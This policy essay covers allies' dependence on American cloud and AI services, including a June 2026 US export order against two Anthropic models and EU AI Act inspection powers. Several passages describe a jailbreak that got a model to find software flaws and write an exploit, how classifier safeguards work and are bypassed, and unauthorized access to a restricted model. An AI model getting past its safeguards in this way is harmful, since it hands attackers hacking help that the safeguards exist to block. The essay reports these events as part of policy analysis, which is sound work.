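The Commerce Department can use export controls to block American technology by destination, use or type of user, including by nationality, without naming a specific target. In June 2026, it used this power to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

The safeguards depend largely on the officials who impose the restrictions. The Treasury often allows time to wind down business, but it can grant less than the 30 days in OFAC's *General License No. 10* (2025). American courts offer some protection. In May 2025, Eric Iverson, an American lawyer at the ICC who was investigating genocide in Sudan, won temporary protection from prosecution, but the ruling covered only him. Three ICC judges are suing to overturn the sanctions on them and the underlying executive order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned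 by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

Sanctions can also do more damage than their text requires, because a cautious supplier would rather lose a customer than risk prosecution. Christakis describes the Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch subsidiary of a Russian company. In April 2022, after the United States and Britain sanctioned the parent company, other banks blocked the subsidiary's accounts and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer support it. It was still solvent when it went bankrupt.

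EU sanctions can also lead American companies to cut off services. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and office software. Microsoft, which was in talks with the EU, restored them days later, after Nayara had sued in Delhi. There is no public evidence that the EU ordered the suspension or the restoration.

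Christakis stressed in September 2025 that such cut-offs had been rare and narrow. That claim is harder to defend after the June 2026 order and the sanctions on the whole court. But Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, still thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger. He sees the June order as a hasty reaction to a reported jailbreak, and argues that if Washington wanted to coerce its allies, it would have better ways than ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling to them.

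This argument is persuasive about cutting off a whole country, which would cost American companies billions, but much less persuasive about cutting off a single institution. The Chicago company's contract with the ICC was worth only about $500,000 a year, and no supplier's profits depend on a customer of that size. A government's AI testing institute is also a small customer.

### The power to obtain data

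The best-known American law that reaches data abroad is the CLOUD Act of 2018. It allows the US government to use ordinary legal process, such as a warrant, to make an American provider hand over data the provider holds or controls abroad. Storing the data in Dublin, for example, doesn't prevent this if the American company can access it.

The CLOUD Act mainly concerns criminal investigations, and separate powers cover foreign intelligence. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel a provider to secretly help it surveil foreigners abroad. That authority lapsed in June 2026, but collection already approved under it continues into 2027. Executive Order 12333 also allows American agencies to tap networks abroad without any provider's help.

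These powers have some limits. Amazon, Microsoft and Google contest some demands in court and try to narrow others. Justice Department guidance from 2017 favours asking the customer for data before going to the provider. Britain and Australia have agreements with Washington that set reciprocal rules for data requests. Executive Order 14086 requires intelligence surveillance to be necessary and proportionate and provides a court to review complaints, but a later president could revoke the order.

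Microsoft disclosed in its report on the second half of 2025 that it had given American authorities content belonging to a business customer in Europe. It is hard to tell how common such handovers are, because American law lets companies report national security demands only in broad numerical ranges and after a delay. A secrecy order may also keep a customer from ever learning that someone has copied its data, whereas it would notice a cut-off at once.

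The main technical defence is encryption. If only the customer holds the key, a provider ordered to hand over data can produce only scrambled files. This works better for stored data than for AI, because a question has to be decrypted before a model can process it. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, is starting to close this gap for running models, but Chavez doesn't consider it a complete solution yet.

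### What a "sovereign cloud" changes

American cloud companies have responded to these worries by selling what they call sovereign clouds. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest kind, in which the American company still owns and runs everything but keeps the data in the customer's region and lets the customer hold the encryption keys. In another kind, a local partner operates the cloud. Google also sells a version with no connection to outside networks.

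Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has its own infrastructure and EU-resident staff, and Amazon designed it to keep running if its connection to the rest of the world fails. Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if the US government forced Microsoft to stop serving them. Microsoft has also promised to challenge any order to suspend its European operations. Meinhardt and colleagues see such promises as an implicit admission that the services are still subject to American jurisdiction.

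A sovereign cloud can therefore slow a cut-off, make it more visible and give the customer time to move. It also reduces the amount of readable data that American authorities can obtain by order. But the parent company, the chips and the software updates usually remain American. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. Nvidia, for example, has helped set up what it calls AI factories in at least 25 countries, often with the national telephone company. Using one may reduce a government's reliance on Amazon or Microsoft, but it increases its reliance on Nvidia.

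Frontier models are harder to make sovereign than email and other office software, which can run for months without an update and still work. If a developer put a closed model on a disconnected cloud in Europe, testers there could keep studying that version after a cut-off, but they wouldn't receive the next one, which is usually the one a government most needs to test.

### Europe's proposed law and the American reply

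In June 2026 the European Commission presented a package of measures on technology sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The package includes the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance. The lowest level requires infrastructure in the EU, while the highest requires control of the whole supply chain, free of interference from countries outside the EU. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work.

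Virkkunen named the CLOUD Act as one reason American providers would struggle to reach the strictest level. Chavez expects the proposal to threaten their access to the middle levels too, although it allows the Commission to certify providers from outside Europe.

Many in Washington dismiss such measures as disguised protectionism, and Chavez agrees that some of them are. Reiners reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, has called Europe's ambitions backward and counterproductive without addressing why Europe has them. Chavez also warns that Europe could spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return. Christakis, who is more sympathetic to European autonomy, says that separate national systems duplicate fixed costs and can be less secure because they miss a global provider's fast security updates.

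The objection about cost is stronger than the one about motive. A rule can favour European companies and still reduce a real risk, and ICC officials accepted higher costs to reduce it. But Chavez also argues that changing the owner of a cloud company doesn't solve the problem if its service still runs on American chips, software or models. The report about ProcoliX also suggests that European ownership isn't enough, since it apparently didn't keep that company from withdrawing.

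For AI testing, the proposed act would do more to protect a government's files than its access to models. An agency could classify its test questions as sensitive and keep them with a provider at one of the higher levels, but the models it most needs to test would still be American.

### Confidential tests on rented computers

Testing a closed model requires the model, software that sends it questions and scores its answers, and somewhere to store the questions and results. The model normally stays with its developer, but the testing software and files could be almost anywhere, and governments publish little about where they keep them. There is no reported case of American sanctions or a CLOUD Act order reaching an AI testing body, so the possible risks to stored test material are inferred from the law and from what happened in The Hague.

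The developer of a hosted model can see the questions that testers send it. If the testers also keep their files on an American cloud, and the provider can decrypt them, the US government could obtain the expected answers and the results too. Intelligence agencies are more likely than criminal investigators to want an ally's questions about pathogens or cyberattacks, so the government would more probably use Section 702 or direct interception than the CLOUD Act, despite the attention the Act gets in Europe.

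A leak could also spoil the test. If a developer trains a model on the leaked questions, even by accident, the model may do well on them without being any safer. Testers would then have to write new questions, and they could no longer fairly compare the new model with older ones.

An institute can remove most of the risk to its archive by keeping its own copies and encryption keys. This costs little, since 100,000 test transcripts of one megabyte each would take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

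If sanctions or export controls forced a provider to withdraw, evaluators would lose access to the model but keep any finished results they had copied. The Treasury's 2025 licence allowed 30 days, or about 21 working days. The EU's code of practice suggests 20 working days for an evaluation, so with similar notice they might finish one last evaluation if the developer kept cooperating.

Losing access would disrupt an audit more. Auditors may have to read internal records on the developer's own systems, in which case they can't keep copies. If access ended halfway through, they would have only their notes and the developer's public statements.

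The Khan affair shows that such statements can be unreliable. In June 2025 a British parliamentarian asked what the government was doing to ensure that foreign companies couldn't unexpectedly withdraw software from public bodies. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) reports that the reply referred to Microsoft's strong denial that it had blocked Khan's account. Seven months later Microsoft gave Parliament the testimony that it had to correct. Ministers and MPs had no records of their own to check even a simple fact about one email account. Claims about how a company trained and tested a frontier model are much harder to verify.

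The sanctions made it harder for the court to use its legal power to investigate, though they did not remove that power. Iverson's lawyer said in 2025 that the Sudan investigation had halted. Thorne later judged that sanctions on individuals had complicated the work without stopping investigations, and expected sanctions on the whole court to be far worse. An allied regulator that restricted an American AI model could likewise keep its legal powers while its officials lost the use of their bank accounts or email. No AI regulator is known to have faced this, and the president would first have to declare its work an extraordinary threat to the United States. He has already made that declaration about the court, whose members include Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan.

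## The June 2026 order that cut foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. It lifted the ban 18 days later. The ban was much broader than the American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which affected one institution and its suppliers. Before the ban, allied governments had already spent two months trying to get an earlier model from the same family, which Anthropic was giving only to organisations it had picked.

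### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It didn't release the model to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that an attacker could have used to crash any machine running it.

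All 11 launch partners were American, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Until about the end of May, Britain's AISI was the only known user outside the United States, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. AISI found in April that the model could carry out cyberattacks that would take human professionals days.

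British banks waited much longer for the model than British testers did. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Anthropic's head for northern Europe said on 16 April that the banks would get it within a week. In late May the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said they still didn't have it. He said Anthropic was willing to provide it, but access was "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", according to Milliken (2026), in *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. In mid-July Harriet Rees, a government-appointed adviser on AI in banking, said only a very small number of banks in Britain had access. Most of them were the British operations of American lenders, according to Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*.

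The White House had objected at the end of April, when Anthropic wanted to expand access to Mythos from 50 organisations to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model for the government's own users, including the National Security Agency. Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). There was more evidence for the fear of misuse, since members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. As far as is publicly known, the White House only stated its opposition and issued no legal order. Still, Anthropic didn't expand the programme substantially until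 June.

None of the European Union's institutions had the model in those weeks. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank pressed for access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks use. Anthropic and the European Commission met four or five times, and Commission officials flew to San Francisco. Around the end of May, Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* (2026). But Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would secure its access.

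Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the big expansion on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries after several weeks of working closely with existing partners and the US government. The Financial Times reported that the countries included Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea. NATO, Samsung and the payments network Swift got access. Anthropic chose organisations whose software is so widely used that, in most cases, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose who should repair software first, but it favours large suppliers over the public bodies that supervise them. Anthropic listed safety testers among its priorities for a later expansion.

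### From the executive order to the shutdown

On the same day, the White House released an executive order on advanced AI and security. The order created a voluntary way for developers to work with the government on releasing frontier models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) noted that it also explicitly barred mandatory government licensing. Federal agencies had until August to set up a formal process for assessing what new models can do in a cyberattack.

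Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He told the company to apply for a licence before exporting Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic failed to comply, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). An order issued ten days earlier had ruled out mandatory licensing.

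Lutnick's letter left Americans in the United States free to use both models. American export rules treat as foreign anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, even if they live in the United States, and any organisation not incorporated there. Anthropic could see where a request came from, but location doesn't reveal citizenship. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

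The shutdown in America probably helped allies, since it gave American customers the same reason to complain. Allies can't rely on that happening again, because a developer that learns to verify its users' nationality could comply with the next such order and keep serving Americans at home.

Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved entities and their foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable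 5 available worldwide the next day.

Mythos 5 took longer to reach allies. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that the offer to ENISA had not yet led to access. By mid-July Anthropic had begun to provide the model outside the United States, while still coordinating the expansion with the US government. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA started testing Mythos 5 about three months after the original offer, but without the newer Mythos 5.1.

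### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak that worked on Fable 5. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was and how the company had responded.

David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed.

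Lutnick's letter contained little evidence for any of this. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters (2026), which had also seen a copy, reported that he acted because officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The reports are compatible because Lutnick named the risk that the export rules require but not the facts that led him to think it was present.

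In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which, as the company understood it, essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

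Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from China's Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released the year before, could write the one demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, a foreign intelligence service could still use other models to produce everything in the Amazon report after Fable 5 was blocked.

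Part of the disagreement comes from the way Anthropic sets its safeguards. Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately made them too strict, so they also block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a safety margin around the dangerous tasks. A minor jailbreak unlocks something in that margin, such as finding a simple bug. A universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of dangerous tasks, and Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable 5. But a government official may see any successful jailbreak as proof that the safeguards have failed.

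Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the tasks in the Amazon report, but weaker evidence about what else more skilled users could have done with the technique, which may have been the government's real concern. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to find the jailbreak minor, and the administration had a reason to find it serious once it had sent the letter. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision and the names of the people who prepared them. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

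Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, without an export order. The administration was evidently worried about more than one company, although it treated Anthropic much more harshly.

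The two sides settled the matter with a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the department had stopped a product whose safeguards its own testers rated highly, though they may have reached that view only afterwards.

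Anthropic has also proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much new capability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they take to use, and how easy they are to discover. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A shared scale would have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one.

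### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security applies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau usually controls an item by adding it to a public list, but it can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreigner.

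He cited two legal grounds. One is a regulation that lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the Bureau some factual basis for this concern, but it found no precedent for using the regulation to require licences for every country. To justify covering every country, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous help from foreigners who would misuse it, which is the point the two sides disputed.

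The other ground is a section of the statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the section's interagency and public notice process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

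Even a valid ground for control covers only exports, so the harder question is what Anthropic was exporting. Exporting ordinarily means sending something out of the country, but the regulations also cover "deemed exports". When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the release is treated as an export to that person's home country, so showing secret chip designs to a German engineer in Texas can count as an export to Germany.

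Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control. The weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly. The government could also try to control dangerous outputs, such as instructions for an attack, as "technology" needed to develop or use other controlled items. The regulations' broad definition of technology gives this approach some support. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and didn't identify any such outputs.

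Access itself does not move the model, which stays in Virginia when someone in Copenhagen sends it a question and gets an answer. The Bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they don't receive the technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In 2016 the Bureau added that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal how the technology works. Users of Fable 5 receive its answers but not its weights or source code. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also controlled weights but not hosted use.

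Commerce's best reply is probably that access can leak technology through distillation. By sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a rival can copy some of its abilities without having the weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the regulations don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

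The House has also acted as if the Bureau lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. If enacted, the bill would remove much of the legal doubt about orders like June's. For now, the critics have the better argument on hosted access, although Rozenshtein finds the overall legal framework at least plausible on its face.

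Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. It dropped the case once access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, recounts in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court decided whether using a model is an export, so the government can argue again that it is. Anthropic had obeyed the order within hours, so an ally would have gained little from a court victory months later.

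### The allies at Evian and Ankara

The leaders of the G7 met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still off. On the way there, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the situation showed what could happen with "overreliance on certain models", according to Fortune (2026). He blamed nobody for the order but thought it would be a mistake not to diversify afterwards. Andrea Renda, who studies AI policy at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told Fortune that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset" and that the order began an era of using American AI as a weapon against traditional allies.

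Britain asked for an exemption. The claim that Washington refused the whole G7 comes from a New York Post article of 16 June, reproduced in full on the blog Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). It quotes an unnamed administration official saying that exempting another country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical". Other outlets repeated the claim, including Human Events in *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), which added no independent source. The New York Post credited the news of Britain's request to the Telegraph, which had separately reported that a British exemption had "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

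There is fairly good evidence that Britain asked and that officials privately rejected the idea, but much less that the administration formally considered and refused a request from each G7 member. The official's reasoning made some sense, because if the danger was a faulty safeguard that Chinese intelligence could get around, a version used from London would have the same fault. That argument is stronger for the public model than for a vetted testing institute, which needs access to faulty safeguards to study them.

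Leaders at the summit discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, raised the idea with both company heads and governments. On the last day, the chief executives of several AI companies joined a working session with the leaders, which the G7 Research Group describes as a first. Nine days later, the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, but the organisations Anthropic named as beneficiaries were American.

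NATO had gained access to Mythos about ten days before the order, and it counts as foreign under the export rules even though the United States is a member. The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by the time NATO leaders met in Ankara in July. The department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

That uncertainty bothered allies more than the 18 days themselves. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance. Omran Sharaf, a United Arab Emirates foreign ministry official, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls so that everyone applied similar standards. The EU evidently disliked the order but still wanted to be inside the American system,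 since it joined Pax Silica, the American-led declaration on AI supply chains, in the last week of June, while its access to Fable 5 was still blocked.

### Selling allies a weaker model

The US government could let American companies sell allies a weaker version of a model, rather than giving them full access or cutting them off. The Diffusion Rule would have ranked countries by how many chips they could buy, and a similar ranking could set how powerful a model each country could use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how easily a developer could do this. Both products use the same weights, so a developer can limit a country to the weaker one with different filters and a list of customers, without training a second model.

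The return of Mythos 5 gives the idea some support. American organisations got it back first, and allies waited weeks or months for it while using Fable 5. By the time ENISA had Mythos 5, a newer version existed. A country could stay one version behind in this way even if no published rule put it in a lower tier.

The delay has other explanations. ENISA and Anthropic spent part of it negotiating security terms, and most American companies didn't have Mythos 5 either. Since October, Anthropic has given security professionals one of three levels of access to its strongest models, based on their work rather than their country. Competition should also make it harder to keep ranking countries for access. Anthropic predicted in June that many rivals would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and the EU already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited. Allies therefore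 seem more likely to get the best models late than to be denied them permanently.

By the time a government tester gets access to a model, the most dangerous version may already be in use elsewhere, including by someone who wants to attack the tester's own country. Testing a weaker version doesn't show what the stronger one can do. For example, when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic's system passes it to the older Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. A tester who ran a set of hacking tasks on Fable 5 and overlooked those notices would measure a mixture of two models.

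### British testing and the American decision

AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. AISI, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break them, according to Anthropic. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Britain therefore had its own evidence about the safeguards that the US government considered inadequate, but its early testing gave it no right to a say in the model's withdrawal. No public account of the decision mentions anyone consulting AISI, and a few days later the British prime minister was asking for an exemption.

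The order also interrupted allied evaluation. CAISI could check the improved safeguards while the controls were in force, but Anthropic would have needed a licence to let AISI do the same with Fable 5, because the order made no exception for allied governments or their testers. The order covered only the two new models, so AISI may have kept access to Mythos Preview, but it couldn't have used that model to check whether Fable 5's new classifier worked.

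The dispute gave the US government more information for auditing models but left allied governments with roughly what they had before. To end it, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government testing. It announced no similar commitments to allied governments, which had to judge the jailbreak from two conflicting public accounts and had no right to see Amazon's report or the US government's assessment of it.

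The United States showed that it could constrain a frontier model everywhere within hours, and allied users may have gained from the stronger safeguards that resulted. Allied governments could still have blocked Fable 5 in their own countries, but they couldn't keep it running or set the terms for its return. In July Rohit Dhawan, another of Britain's banking advisers, suggested designating AI companies as critical suppliers to the financial sector, which would put them under British regulators. Britain could then impose conditions on Anthropic, but the Commerce Department could still switch the model off again.

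## The European Union's power to inspect models it does not host

The European Union already has the kind of authority over AI companies that Dhawan suggested for British regulators. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to any general-purpose model on the European market, even if the developer and its computers are in California. The European Commission has been able to enforce those rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. No other American ally is known to have a comparable legal right to inspect American models. By early December, however, the Commission had publicly used only its mildest power, asking questions.

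### What the Commission can demand

The Act's strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models powerful enough to do serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the Diffusion Rule, so the European rules apply to models that the American control on weights would not have covered. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding the rules by using very efficient algorithms.

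Article 55 requires the providers of these models to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Four other articles let the Commission check compliance and enforce these requirements.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Reported use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers |
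| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through experts it appoints | None |
| 93 | Request fixes, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| 101 | Fine the provider | None |

Under Article 92, the Commission can order an evaluation only if the documents don't settle whether a provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

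Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.2 billion. Refusing access to a model or supplying false information can also lead to a fine.

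Article 92 mentions access through an API or to source code. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation in force since 10 August, also lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and tools to inspect and change the system's state during testing. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and it isn't limited to those. The provider may not impose restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation. In researchers' terms, this covers everything from black-box to white-box access.

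The regulation also lets the Commission make a provider switch off logging that would record what the Commission does with the model, as far as the confidentiality of the evaluation requires it. This is stronger protection than most testers could get by contract. But the Commission would have to trust the provider to have switched the logs off, and its order would go to the developer, not to the cloud company that owns the machines or to American intelligence agencies.

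In urgent cases the Commission can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs a preliminary finding that the provider broke the Act and a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest. The US Commerce Department needed no finding of wrongdoing for its June 2026 order, which took the models offline worldwide. A European order would remove a model only from Europe, so a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a European hospital.

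### What the Code of Practice adds

The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies have to show this another way.

A company that has signed the code's safety chapter must give the AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk, normally by the time it releases the model. The report must describe the model, the tests, the remaining risks and the company's reasons for accepting them, and include any available reports from outside evaluators. The code therefore gives the Commission much more information than a British or Japanese regulator can demand, but the company doesn't need the AI Office to approve the report or reply to it before releasing the model.

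The code also requires independent outside evaluation, with two main exceptions. A company can skip it if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can test a frontier model well and many of those depend on developers for access or income.

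The AI Office is now working out which evaluators count as qualified. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators on skill and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. When the Commission appoints its own experts, it must also consider whether they had a contract with any provider in the previous year. These conditions are reasonable, but strict scoring would leave even fewer evaluators to choose from.

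By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral had signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list. All of these companies still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that even good access would leave the AI Office with a blind spot, because developers still decide largely for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nothing requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public list of such choices, on which companies would report what they decided while remaining free to decide as they wish. Model reports already cover part of this, since companies must explain in them why they consider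 a risk acceptable. But the AI Office can't easily compare the answers if each company uses its own terms, and a shared list would make that easier.

### Who has tested the American models

The EU tested at least two of the most capable American models in 2026, but the tests it has confirmed are by ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, which doesn't enforce the AI Act. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and said it had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

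OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported. ENISA had waited about three months for Mythos 5. It tested neither model before release, so its findings came too late to affect either developer's decision to release.

According to The Next Web, neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA has. If the model's safeguards are on, ENISA may underestimate what the model could do without them. Nothing public indicates that ENISA has the weights or the employee-level access that the Commission could demand under Article 92.

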